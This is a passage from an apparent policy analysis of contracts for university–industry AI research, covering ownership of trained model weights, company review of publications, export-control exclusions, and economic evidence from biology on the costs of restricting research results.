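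Owning the tuned weights may not be enough to use them. Under the data use agreement, each party may use the other's background artifacts only for the project, and continued use requires a separate licence. If a university tunes an unreleased model contributed by a frontier company, the university could own the new weights under Option A or C but be unable to run them after the project ends.

A separate choice about deployment can also limit what an owner may do with the weights. In one version, the participant may deploy the project's models within the United States, and the department and laboratory wait two years before distributing non-public artifacts outside the government. In the other, the department and the laboratory's operator get the deployment licence, and the participant may pass the artifacts only to its support contractors. Combined with Option C, this second version would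 leave the participant owning weights that it could not distribute beyond those contractors.

The rule on publication is lighter. Under the bridge agreement, the template for working with a national laboratory, when one party wants to publish, the other has 30 days to submit written objections "to be considered" by the first. The objecting party cannot veto publication, although both parties must still keep protected data confidential.

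**How widely the templates may apply.** The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reported 278 Genesis Mission selections in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. The participants include 142 universities and 157 companies, and the largest project is to receive $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that the first-year total had reached 297 by October.

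These figures show how many teams might use the templates, but not what they signed. Selecting a project did not commit the department to fund it, and the department planned to share editable versions of the documents during negotiations. The announcements don't break the projects down by ownership option, so it would be premature to call Option C common practice.

### A contract that makes the trained model public

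Microsoft has published a template, the *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, that has the opposite result from PBOS. One organisation supplies data and another uses it to train a model. The second organisation must keep the data confidential and delete it when the agreement ends, which by default is after a year. It must also release the trained model, including the weights, under an open-source licence.

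The drafters say in their comments that open release should encourage organisations to share data, because the wider community will benefit. That may persuade a hospital or public agency that wants better tools and does not sell them, but it would not persuade the marketplace in the PBOS negotiation, because its competitors would be free to use the model.

The template also allows for uncertainty about whether the law recognises rights in a trained model. The supplier licenses to the user any such rights it may hold, and Microsoft explains in a comment that the clause is deliberately worded not to acknowledge that they exist. The clause would still cover them if some jurisdiction might recognise them, now or later. A PBOS contract could use a similar clause in the other direction, with the university transferring to the company any rights it may have in the weights.

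The user's two main duties can conflict, because the user must not disclose the training data but must release a model that may have memorised some of it. If outsiders could extract private records from the weights, releasing the model as required might breach the confidentiality clause. The parties would need to test the model for memorised data before release, and to agree in advance what happens if it fails.

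Still, the Microsoft template shows that the data-exposure rule is a commercial choice. A supplier of private data can agree to an open model, and the law does not automatically give the data's owner ownership of the weights.

### Limits set by public money

If a federal agency pays for part of the work, the Bayh-Dole rules apply to the resulting inventions and may limit the parties' choice of owner. Under the patent terms in the Department of Energy templates, a university or other nonprofit generally needs the agency's approval before it assigns American rights in an invention. An exclusive licensee for the United States must normally manufacture the resulting products substantially there. The government can also require further licences, for example if the owner is doing too little to bring the invention into use.

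None of this applies directly to a set of weights, but other federal terms may. UIDP describes a sliding scale of government rights in software and technical data, taken largely from defence procurement rules. The government typically gets unlimited rights if it paid for everything, rights for government purposes if it shared the cost, and narrower rights if a company paid for everything. Those rights take precedence over anything the university has promised the sponsor. A company that wants exclusive control of a model should find out whether any federal grant is paying for the students, the computing or the data preparation.

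Genesis teams must also certify that they have enough rights in every component of a delivered model, including any pretrained model they started from, for the department to deploy it on its science cloud. A team that builds on a frontier company's proprietary model would need that company's permission, no matter how the team divides its own results.

American tax law also limits universities, because many laboratories are in buildings that the university financed with tax-exempt bonds, and the exemption is at risk if private businesses use the buildings too much. UIDP refers negotiators to two Internal Revenue Service procedures, from 1997 and 2007. The 2007 procedure protects a university that keeps title to the products of basic research and gives the sponsor no more than a free, non-exclusive licence. It also protects a university that charges the sponsor a competitive price for using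 the technology, provided that the university and the sponsor set the price once the technology is available for use.

A clause that gives the company all trained weights in advance, at no separate price, appears to fit neither arrangement. The university may still be able to accept it, because the rules allow a small amount of private use and training on the company's own machines takes place outside the university's facilities. But the university's tax advisers should review the clause before anyone signs.

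In the European Union, the concern is that a publicly funded university might subsidise a company by giving it valuable rights too cheaply. The European Commission's framework on research aid accepts a collaboration that meets any one of four conditions:

- The company bears the full cost of the project.
- The university keeps all the intellectual property from its own work, and the parties may disseminate widely any results that give rise to none.
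- The division of rights reflects the partners' contributions and interests.
- The company pays the university a market price for the rights it receives.

The second condition suits an open project but is awkward for PBOS. Under that condition, the parties should be able to share the weights if these give rise to no intellectual property, but PBOS keeps them secret. A European university using PBOS would do better to rely on one of the other three conditions. The third seems the most natural, because it takes account of the data and computing that the company contributes. The parties should also agree the terms before the work starts, because the Lambert guidance warns that they may need to show that the research was collaborative.

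### Choosing an owner

**Company ownership** is the simplest way to keep weights secret, since one party controls the copies and is responsible for any leak. It has precedents outside AI. When a company holds the regulatory permission to test a drug or device in a clinical trial, the University of Rochester lets the company own the data that the university generates, but keeps the right to use the data for publication and internal research. UIDP describes a contract in which the University of Utah let Dayamed own all the intellectual property from a project in return for shares in the company.

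The company may delete the model, go bankrupt or lose interest, and the academics then can't check or extend their published results. A research licence helps only while the model still exists, so the contract should require the company to keep a copy for some years. The Lambert guidance suggests returning ownership to the university if the company does not exploit the results, but warns that such a clause may fail if the company is insolvent.

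**University ownership** is the usual starting point in the United States, and it lets researchers build on the model and share it with colleagues. The company can still get a licence, often through an option. Under the University of Central Florida's *Industry-Sponsored Innovation Partnership Program* (2026), an option on a non-exclusive commercial licence costs 5 percent of the research contract, and the terms are not negotiable.

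If a university owned a model trained on private records, it could not publish the model or license it to others, and it would be responsible for keeping it secure. University ownership makes much more sense for models trained on public data, unless the sponsor paid for the training.

**Joint ownership** is usually the worst choice for weights, even though it can look like a fair way to end an argument. Its effect depends on the country. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, each co-owner can use jointly owned intellectual property without the other's permission unless they agree otherwise. In England, a co-owner of a patent needs the other's consent to grant a licence. UIDP's accords conflict on money. The software accord lets joint owners exploit the software without accounting to each other, while the copyright accord requires co-authors to account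 for their profits.

Joint ownership also means that either co-owner can end trade secret protection for both by publishing the weights. The Lambert working group recommends avoiding joint ownership where possible and giving different results to different parties instead. Genesis teams that choose Option B should at least specify who may copy, license and publish the model.

**Split ownership** follows that recommendation and is the best of the four for most mixed projects. It lets the university keep what it needs for its next paper and the company keep what it needs for its product. The main risk is that an artifact is left unlisted. The Genesis templates suggest a remedy, a register that records whether each artifact is background or a project result, who owns it and which licences apply. The parties could update the register during the project and agree on a default owner for anything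 missing from it.

If ownership is split, each side also needs a licence to use what the other owns. The University of Michigan does not grant rights to background intellectual property in its research agreements. A company could therefore own a trained model and still lack permission to use the older university code that runs it.

For a frontier developer, the split needs a basis other than private data. The parties could apply the Lambert idea to each artifact separately, giving the weights to whoever supplied the private data or paid for the training run, and the code to whoever employed the people who wrote it. Paying for the computing would then give a sponsor a claim to the weights, but not to everything else. Spending on a large training run mostly produces the weights, while the architecture and code depend more on the researchers' work.

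The two grounds for owning weights should last for different lengths of time. A claim based on private records should continue for as long as the weights could reveal them, while one based on the cost of computing is weaker once the company has had time to recover its money. The Lambert guidance mentions a period of exclusive rights, after which both sides may exploit the results. This arrangement would suit a model trained on public text.

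Applying the test to each artifact separately leaves at least one hard case, the records of small trial runs. Together, these runs can use a great deal of the company's computing, but the university's researchers may have designed all of them, so a test based on contribution could favour either side. The records contain no private data but can be valuable to a competitor. The parties should name an owner for them at the start.

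## Setting the right to publish and the length of company review

Owning a result doesn't settle who may publish work about it, and research contracts deal with publication in a separate clause. For example, a university can own its training code but still have to let the company review every paper about it. Academics can also publish measurements they made with trained weights that the company owns.

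### The steps in a publication clause

Most publication clauses set out the same steps. The academics send the company a draft, and the company has a fixed period to check it for its confidential information and for inventions worth patenting. The academics remove the confidential information. If the draft discloses an invention, they delay publishing until someone files a patent application.

The clause should state which step must wait for the company's review. Some contracts require the company to see the draft before the academics submit it to a journal, while others require this only before publication. Peer review often takes months, so a company review that runs at the same time may add no delay.

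The clause should also cover a company that never replies. UIDP's *Contract Accord 3* (2019) recommends a time-limited right to review and comment that "does not restrict publication through inaction", which in practice means the university can publish if the company hasn't replied by the deadline.

A clause on deletion is harder to draft. Under UIDP's principles, universities should remove a company's confidential information from a paper. But in the accord's account of the industry view, the results may also be "dependent on or derived from" such information. Suppose researchers calculate the average discount in a million marketplace transcripts. The company never gave them that number, but it comes entirely from the company's records. If "confidential information" includes anything derived from the transcripts, the company could delete most of the findings.

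In *Publication Concerns & Pitfalls*, a University of Texas drafting guide, Ramsey suggests stating in the contract that study results are not confidential information for the purposes of publication. A company with sensitive records can still ask for a list of figures that will not be published, such as total sales. Ramsey also warns drafters to read the rest of the contract, because a confidentiality section that covers the results, or a sentence elsewhere that gives the sponsor ownership of them, can undo a good publication clause.

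### The Ohio template as a timeline

Ohio's Attorney General, its Board of Regents and technology transfer officers developed common contract templates for research at the state's universities. Under the Ohio Attorney General's *Master Sponsored Agreement*, the sponsor has 30 days after receiving a draft to object, and may do so only on the ground that the draft contains something patentable. The university then delays publication for up to 60 days after receiving the objection so that it can file for a patent.

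Suppose the company receives a draft on 1 March 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The 30 days begin |
| 11 March | If the university receives an objection today, the wait ends by 10 May |
| 31 March | Last day to object; without an objection, the academics may submit the paper the next day |
| 30 May | Latest end of the wait, if the university received the objection on 31 March |

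The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* describes the total as 90 days in which the sponsor can get a patent application filed or agree with the authors on wording that doesn't disclose the invention. Universities may agree to slightly longer periods in special circumstances. Ohio State University's *Template Sponsored Research Agreement* (2019) uses the same two numbers but counts the 60 days from the end of the review period. An early objection therefore doesn't bring forward the final date, which could be 30 May in either case.

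Wright State University's *Sponsored Research Agreement*, a version for single projects, also requires the university to "redact the disputed information" as well as hold the paper back. It is unclear whether the academics could publish the redacted paper during the 60 days. A drafter who wants to allow this should say so in the agreement.

A ninety-day review is awkward in machine learning, where researchers work towards fixed conference deadlines. To be sure of meeting a 15 May 2027 deadline, a laboratory would have to send the company its draft by 14 February, but many teams are still running experiments in the week before a deadline. It helps to settle the patent question before there is a draft. The Ohio template already requires the university to tell the sponsor about new intellectual property during the project, so the sponsor could decide then whether it wants a patent.

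The template applies to talks as well as papers. *Prepublication disclosure of scientific results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018) draws on a survey of 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields. In seven of the fields, most researchers disclosed results before publication. Researchers did this to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators. A month's notice before every talk makes such disclosure harder, so the contract could exempt material the company has already cleared.

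The Ohio template also has a gap for AI projects, because its publication article doesn't let the sponsor remove confidential information. The Attorney General's own commentary treats a review for that purpose as normal. A company lending its transcripts would presumably need the separate non-disclosure agreement that the Attorney General's working group drafted. Ohio State University's template puts the protection in the publication clause and lets the sponsor have its confidential information deleted "as a matter of right".

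### Theses

Publication delays can be more serious for students than for professors because they can keep a student from graduating. The Ohio template lists theses and dissertations among the permitted publications but doesn't exempt them from review, so a thesis could be delayed for the full 90 days.

Under Ohio State's template, if the university thinks the clause could delay a student's graduation, it notifies the sponsor, and they discuss in good faith how to keep the student on schedule without losing patent rights. This offers some protection, but the template doesn't cover what happens if they can't agree. A sample clause in Ramsey's guide is firmer because it exempts theses from the patent delay.

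A full exemption for theses is difficult because a thesis in a public library can count as a publication in patent law, so the company has to file its patent application before the thesis becomes public. One solution is to let the student submit and defend the thesis on time, before examiners who have agreed to confidentiality, and have the library hold back the public copy for up to 60 days. When choosing a topic, students whose work depends on company data should also find out what they can include, since a deletion shortly before the defence could remove a whole chapter.

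### Comment and approval

A right to comment lets the company ask for changes, while a right to approve lets it stop the paper. The two clauses may differ by only a few words. Ramsey's sample of a sponsor's clause gives the university "the right at Sponsor's discretion" to publish, which lets the sponsor refuse publication. The sponsor receives the draft "for the purposes of approval" and may delay publication by another 180 days to protect patents. Ramsey deletes the sponsor's discretion, replaces approval with "review and comment", and cuts the 180 days to 60.

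The University of Cincinnati's *Research* rule bars sponsors from having "editorial control" over results or conclusions. Sponsors may offer comments, but a contract can't require the author to accept them. The vice president for research can approve an exception if the lead researcher asks for one in writing.

| Source | Company's review | Further delay for patents | Theses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Attorney General | 30 days | Up to 60 days from receipt of the objection | Same review as other publications |
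| Ohio State University | 30 days | Up to 60 days after the review period | Parties discuss a plan to protect graduation |
| University of Cincinnati | Up to 120 days | Within the same 120 days | No interference with degree requirements |
| Ramsey | 30 to 60 days | 30 to 90 days | Exempt from the patent delay |

Cincinnati's two periods run at the same time, so its limit is shorter than it looks. Ramsey's upper limits add up to 150 days. The PBOS agreement allows 30 days for review and up to 90 for patents, which is within Ramsey's ranges. The University of Texas System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* treats a review as short as 10 days as reasonable.

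According to UIDP, some universities let a sponsor approve publications in rare cases, such as those involving national security or public health, and others never do. Companies may also want the right to approve a joint paper, or at least the parts their employees wrote. This is likely to come up often in AI, where company engineers may be co-authors. The contract should let the academics publish their own part, with an acknowledgement, if the company withdraws the part its employees wrote.

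UIDP also advises against side agreements between the researchers and the company. A professor who informally promises to wait for a product launch before publishing has accepted a restriction that the university's contract office doesn't know about. In the United States, such a promise can create legal trouble for the whole project.

### How a veto can bring in export controls

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If a university gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign graduate student, even on its own campus, the law treats this as an export (a "deemed export"), and the university may need a government licence.

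Universities mostly avoid the problem by relying on the fundamental research exclusion. *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security ...". Technology and software that come out of such research are outside the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so without restriction.

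If a contract lets the sponsor veto papers, the researchers are no longer free to publish, so the exclusion stops applying. The university must then check whether the regulations control the technology and whether any foreign nationals are working on it. It may need to apply for licences or keep some students off the project.

A project that loses the exclusion may not need a licence, but the university still has to check. According to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), the need for a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the planned use. Ohio State warns sponsors in its template that any publication restriction voids the exemption, and it requires the project plan to include the cost of the extra compliance work. At Cincinnati, under the Ohio Administrative Code, contracts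 that fail to qualify because of publication restrictions go to the general counsel.

The BIS rule still allows a sponsor two kinds of review:

- It may check that publication would not compromise patent rights, if this causes no more than a temporary delay.
- It may check that the paper would not inadvertently reveal proprietary information that the sponsor itself gave to the researchers.

The regulation doesn't set a maximum number of days for company review. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* treats a review as a restriction if it lasts longer than the sponsor reasonably needs to filter out its proprietary data. It treats a general requirement to withhold a paper "pending review" the same way. A time limit therefore helps preserve the exclusion as well as keep the academics on schedule. Results that lose the exclusion can qualify again once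 every restriction has expired or the parties have removed it.

The separate rules for military technology are stricter. Under the text in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, research does not qualify as fundamental research if a university accepts "other restrictions on publication". The Ohio Attorney General notes that these rules do not expressly allow either kind of sponsor review. A project with military uses may need a narrower clause.

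The exclusion also applies only to what comes out of the research. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* (2019) stresses that it doesn't cover controlled information that goes in, and a company's unreleased AI model weights would be an input. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two of its models, and lifted the controls nearly three weeks later. A foreign student whose project depended on one of those models could not have used the exclusion to keep access.

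Results that the parties decide to keep secret are also outside the exclusion. Under PBOS, the architecture and code would normally qualify because the university has promised to publish them, but weights trained on the company's data would not, because the company keeps them. If the regulations control such weights, a university using them under the PBOS research licence must check which members of the laboratory may handle them, even if the project as a whole is called "open science".

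The exclusion goes back to a 1985 presidential directive that is still in force, but Mayer Brown describes growing pressure on it, mainly over research ties with China. One proposed law would bar federal money for fundamental research with certain Chinese institutions. A multiyear contract should provide for renegotiation if the rules change.

The BIS rule distinguishes what the sponsor supplied from what the project produced. PBOS instead classifies artifacts by whether they have been through training on company data. Under both tests, the academics may publish a new training method but not the marketplace's transcripts. But suppose the academics find that the company's model performs badly for one group of users. The company can ask them to delete the private records quoted in the paper. If it can also suppress the finding, the university has accepted a restriction on publication.

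### What surveys show about delay and secrecy

Contract language doesn't show how often companies hold papers back. The best-known figures come from the life sciences. In *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed faculty at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. About 20 percent said publication of their results had been delayed by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. About 9 percent had refused to share results with other university scientists.

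Academics with research relationships with industry were more likely to report delays, and the association was stronger for those commercialising their own work. But some of the reasons for delay, such as protecting a lead, have nothing to do with a sponsor. The survey's six-month threshold is about twice the 90 days in the Ohio template, so the survey provides little evidence about delays of the length contracts usually allow.

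Cohen, Florida, Randazzese and Walsh (1998) studied American university-industry research centres. Just over half let participating companies delay publication, and about a third let them have information deleted from papers. These figures describe what companies were allowed to do, which is probably more than they did. Thursby and Thursby surveyed businesses that license university inventions, and many reported asking for publication delays. The survey covered only firms that had already chosen to deal with universities, so it can't show how many others stayed away because they wanted more secrecy.

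Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2015) surveyed academics in Germany and found that those with industry sponsors were more likely to report delay and secrecy, which makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to American biology. The survey doesn't establish that sponsors cause the secrecy, because companies may choose to fund commercially valuable work that academics would have kept quiet about anyway. For example, a researcher who plans to start a company may delay a paper to file a patent and also attract a sponsor.

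In a later survey by Blumenthal, 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of other life scientists said they had withheld data, according to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*. Those who did were more likely to have relationships with industry "beyond funding of their research". If consulting work or shares in a company contribute more to secrecy than research grants do, a good publication clause in the sponsored research agreement will prevent only part of it.

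Evidence on computer science is thin. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences, with a comparison group in computer science and chemical engineering. Of the life scientists, 23 percent had asked for information, data, materials or programming behind published research and been refused, and about half said that withholding had slowed their work. The paper concluded that withholding was more of a problem in the life sciences than in the two comparison fields.

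That finding is encouraging, but it is more than twenty years old and dates from when a laboratory could run most computer science experiments on its own machines. No survey seems to have measured delay or deletion under contracts between universities and frontier developers. Comparing papers by the same laboratory with and without a sponsor would give better evidence. Universities could make this possible by recording when each draft went to a company, when the company replied and what it asked the authors to remove.

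### Applying the clause to frontier models

A frontier developer that relies on secrecy gains little from delaying publication to file a patent, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing. It may worry more about a discovery that would help competitors, such as a better mix of training data, which the standard clause lets the academics publish. UIDP says that keeping project results as trade secrets is generally incompatible with a university's aim of publishing, and a company veto over publication would put the fundamental research exclusion at risk. The developer would be safer keeping its most sensitive training work out of joint projects.

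A company can also use the patent delay to stall publication for other reasons. It could object that a paper contains something patentable, wait 60 days and never ask anyone to file. To prevent this, the contract can require the company to identify the invention in its objection and commit to paying for the application. The delay would then end on the day the application is filed, or as soon as the company decides not to pursue a patent.

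Even a 90-day delay imposed in good faith is long in this field. Masnick (2026) reports that Anthropic first offered its Mythos-class models to a limited group of organisations and released a newer version about two months later, in early June 2026. If academics had sent Anthropic a draft about the first version on 10 April, a full 90-day wait would have lasted until 9 July, when readers would have wanted to know about the newer version. Such a wait reduces the value of a safety test of one model more than that of a method that works on many. For tests of particular models, ten days of review and no patent delay would be more sensible, since a test result rarely contains an invention.

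Unreleased models need a separate rule. A developer that gives academics early access to a model can reasonably ask them not to reveal the model's name, size or existence, because it supplied the model. The test scores, however, are results of the research. The contract could list the facts that remain confidential until launch and set a fixed date on which the restriction ends even if the launch slips. Otherwise, a developer that cancelled the model could hold back the paper indefinitely.

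Research can also be impossible to repeat even when the company fully honours the publication clause. The clauses in the Ohio templates cover "methods and results", and a paper that describes the method in words and reports the scores would satisfy them. Genetics shows that published papers can leave out information other researchers need. HealthDay's *Selfish Science* reported a survey of 1,849 researchers in which colleagues had turned down about 10 percent of requests for additional information on published work. The geneticists had made about nine requests each on average, so 47 percent had been refused at least once, and 28 percent said they had been unable to confirm published results.

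An AI contract should therefore name the code, configuration files, test data and logs that the academics may release with a paper, and its licensing clause should be consistent with that release. The Ohio template gives the sponsor a first option to negotiate a licence to the university's software, and the university may license it to others only if three months pass without a deal. An open-source release licenses the software to everyone, so if the university discloses its training code to the sponsor with the draft on 1 March, it could submit the paper on 1 April but might have to withhold the code until 1 June. The parties can avoid this by excluding from the option any software they have agreed to release.

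### What developers' university programmes disclose

OpenAI's NextGenAI is a $50 million programme with 15 research institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Caltech and Oxford. The University of Michigan receives credits for using OpenAI's models, research grants, and money for computing from a provider of its choice, according to its *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. It will also run joint research projects with OpenAI. The Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* describes Oxford's five-year arrangement, which includes grants for researchers who work with OpenAI and a pilot project to digitise library collections, including 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884.

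Neither announcement gives terms on publication, company review or ownership, and the contracts do not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI sees papers before publication, how long it may take to review them, or whether it can ask for deletions. The terms may well differ between parts of the programme. A historian who uses model credits to transcribe old dissertations has little that OpenAI would want to check, while a joint project on training methods could raise every problem discussed in this section.

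The policies of two NextGenAI members, Ohio State and the University of Mississippi, give a little indirect evidence about whether OpenAI can veto publication. Ohio State's standard contract lets researchers publish unless the project plan provides otherwise, and the University of Mississippi tells its researchers that accepting publication restrictions can end fundamental research status. These policies make a veto unlikely at either university, but a university can agree to different terms for a large partner.

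Academics who join such a programme should ask their contract office for the publication clause before they start work, and check whether it covers grants and credits as well as joint projects. They should also read the models' terms of service, which could restrict what they may do with the outputs. Universities could publish the clause without revealing the price or the research plan, so that other universities could compare it with their own offers.

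## Estimating what open access gains and what restriction costs

How hard a university should bargain over the release of code, data or weights depends on how much research others would do with them. Economists have measured this follow-on research mainly in biology, by counting later citations, new authors and new products.

Owners try harder to restrict results they expect to be valuable, so a simple comparison of open and restricted results would mislead. The better studies use an event that changed access to some results but not to similar ones. They compare the change in follow-on research for the affected results with the change for the others over the same years, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

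### Patents granted after publication

A biologist can publish a discovery and also apply for a patent on it, which is usually granted years later. Murray and Stern used this delay as an experiment in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (working paper 2005, journal article 2007). They took 340 research articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999 and matched 169 of them to an American patent on the same discovery, granted on average about three years after the article. The patent office kept most of these applications secret until it granted them, so at least some readers first learned of the patent when it was granted.

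Murray and Stern compared each article's citations before and after the patent grant, using the unpatented articles to account for how citations normally change with age. Citations fell by 9 to 17 percent after the grant, depending on the statistical model. Four years after the grant the drop was more than 25 percent, though the estimates for single years are imprecise. The decline was clearest for articles with no company authors, perhaps because readers expect companies to patent their work and so avoid it from the start.

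The patented articles had attracted 15 to 18 percent more citations in their early years, and this lead might have faded even without a patent. To check, Murray and Stern compared the patented articles only with one another, using differences in how long each patent took. Citations again fell by 14 to 17 percent in the simplest version of this test. A harder problem is that a missing citation can mean several things. For example, a scientist may have dropped an experiment, or done it and cited a different paper.

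Bergemann and colleagues cite this study in the PBOS proposal when they describe "a market failure in scientific production", in which the cost of negotiating contracts deters worthwhile collaborations. The study doesn't measure that effect, because its sample contains only published articles and so excludes collaborations that never started. Bergemann and colleagues may still be right, but the evidence would have to come from another source, such as a university's records of negotiations that ended without a signed agreement. Murray and Stern also point out that they did not measure any extra research or commercial development that patents encourage, so their result can't show which policy is best.

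### Engineered mice after the DuPont agreements

In the 1980s, Harvard researchers engineered the Oncomouse, a mouse prone to cancer, and the chemical company DuPont obtained an exclusive licence to the patent. DuPont also controlled Cre-lox, a technique for switching a gene on or off in one type of tissue. It demanded royalties on whatever scientists discovered with the mice, asked to review their papers and limited sharing between laboratories.

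After years of protest from scientists, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. The agreements allowed the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, to distribute both kinds to non-profit researchers under a simple licence. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had previously needed a costly licence and had to send DuPont annual progress reports, but now they filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee.

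Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, followed 2,171 types of mice, each linked to the article that first described it. The agreements covered 130 of them, 28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco. The comparison group was 1,895 "knock-out" mice, in which researchers had disabled a gene, and 146 mice with natural mutations. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out method but didn't enforce it. Scientists who use one of these mice usually cite the original article, so citations measure use better here than in the patent study.

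Annual citations to the affected mice rose by 30 percent relative to the comparison group. The gain was 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent after that. Most of it came from senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse before, whose citations rose by 38 percent. The 13 percent rise among those who had was not statistically significant. The subjects of the research also changed. In the lecture slides *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) reports a 26 percent rise in keywords that were new to research on a given mouse and no significant change in the old ones.

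The 30 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. When the team allowed citations for the affected mice to follow their own trend, the immediate gain shrank to about 15 percent and then grew by roughly 5 percent a year. Some scientists may also have switched from other mice, in which case the citation gain overstates the growth in total research.

The usual argument for restriction is that people will make fewer useful things if others can use them cheaply. Murray and colleagues examine this with a simple model of research in two stages. A first researcher makes a discovery and a second turns it into something worth *V*. Each succeeds with probability *p* and costs a wage *w*. *A* is the chance that someone able to do the second stage comes across the discovery, and *ψ* is the extra share of the proceeds that openness hands to the second stage. The discovery is then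 worth this much to whoever pays for the first stage:

*A* × *p* × (*pV* − *ψ* − *w*) − *w*

Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is one half and *w* is 10. If the discovery is restricted, *A* is 0.5 and *ψ* is zero, so the first stage breaks even. If openness raises *A* to 0.9 and the cost *ψ* to 10, the first stage is worth 3.5. If *A* rises only to 0.6 with the same *ψ*, the first stage loses 1. In this example, openness pays the originator only when it brings in many more people who can take the work further.

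The published version of the mouse study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is reassuring about academics, who gain when others cite them, but it is much weaker evidence about a company that earns its money by selling access.

DuPont also kept its commercial rights under the agreements, and companies still had to buy a licence. So the gain in research came from a cheap, standard licence for non-profit laboratories, which is a much smaller concession than giving the technology away.

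### Celera's gene data

Celera was a private company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. It published a draft in 2001 and used contracts to control the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research but couldn't redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to use it commercially had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

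Of the biological cases, this one comes closest to a company lending a private dataset. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a working paper later revised and published in 2013, traced 1,682 Celera genes in three ways:

- **Against other genes sequenced in 2001.** By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Diagnostic tests used 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.
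- **Against the same gene later on.** Once a gene became public, it attracted about 0.11 more papers a year, when the average for all genes was 0.24.
- **Against Celera genes released a year earlier.** The public project released 1,047 of the genes in 2002 and 635 in 2003. The flow of new papers soon evened out, but knowledge of what the later genes do stayed behind.

The comparison with other genes exaggerates the harm, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first. Adjusting for how much scientists had already written about each gene shrinks the gap, and Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30 percent. The comparison between release years is the most convincing, since earlier publications did not predict which Celera genes would be released in 2002. Its results are consistent with scientists permanently losing a year of research for each extra year of restriction.

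Free academic use didn't prevent this, and Williams suggests that unclear terms were one reason. One scientist wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to commercialise their work eventually and avoided genes that would require negotiating with Celera. A research licence can therefore deter the people it is meant to help if they can't tell what it permits.

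Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, so the loss to science as a whole could be smaller than 20 to 30 percent. Celera's entry may also have sped up the whole field, since the public project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Williams estimates the loss from the restriction by assuming that Celera would have taken part even without it. The same caution applies to a company dataset, because if the company would refuse to collaborate without keeping the weights, there would be no model at all without that restriction.

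### Deposits in biological resource centres

Biological resource centres store cells, microbes and other materials, check them and supply them to laboratories. A scientist who wants a cell line can order it from a centre instead of depending on the goodwill of whoever first grew it. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied materials that moved into these centres for reasons unrelated to the materials. They identified the journal articles about each material and compared those articles' citations before and after the move with citations to other articles.

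Some of the difference came from which materials went to the centres. But depositing a material also raised citations by itself, and Furman and Stern found in a 2006 draft that this effect grew over time. Stern told MIT News that making materials available lowers the cost of the next round of research and makes that research more precise.

The study can't easily separate the effect of access from that of quality control. A centre certifies that a sample is correctly labelled, and scientists may value that as much as access to the sample. The equivalent for a model would be a stable, documented version with its settings and test results, because weights alone are hard to use correctly, even if they are easy to download.

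### Evidence that patents matter less

*Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, summarized earlier work as suggesting that patents and similar rights might deter 30 percent or more of follow-on innovation. It then described early results from a new study that pointed the other way.

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so they would have attracted more work anyway. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would hide any harm from patenting.

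One way around this is to compare genes in successful patent applications with genes in failed ones, since somebody wanted to patent all of them. The other, as Ouellette (2015) notes in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, uses differences between patent examiners, some of whom grant more patents than others. A gene whose application happens to reach a lenient examiner is more likely to be patented, for a reason unrelated to its value. On both tests, gene patents had on average no important effect on follow-on innovation.

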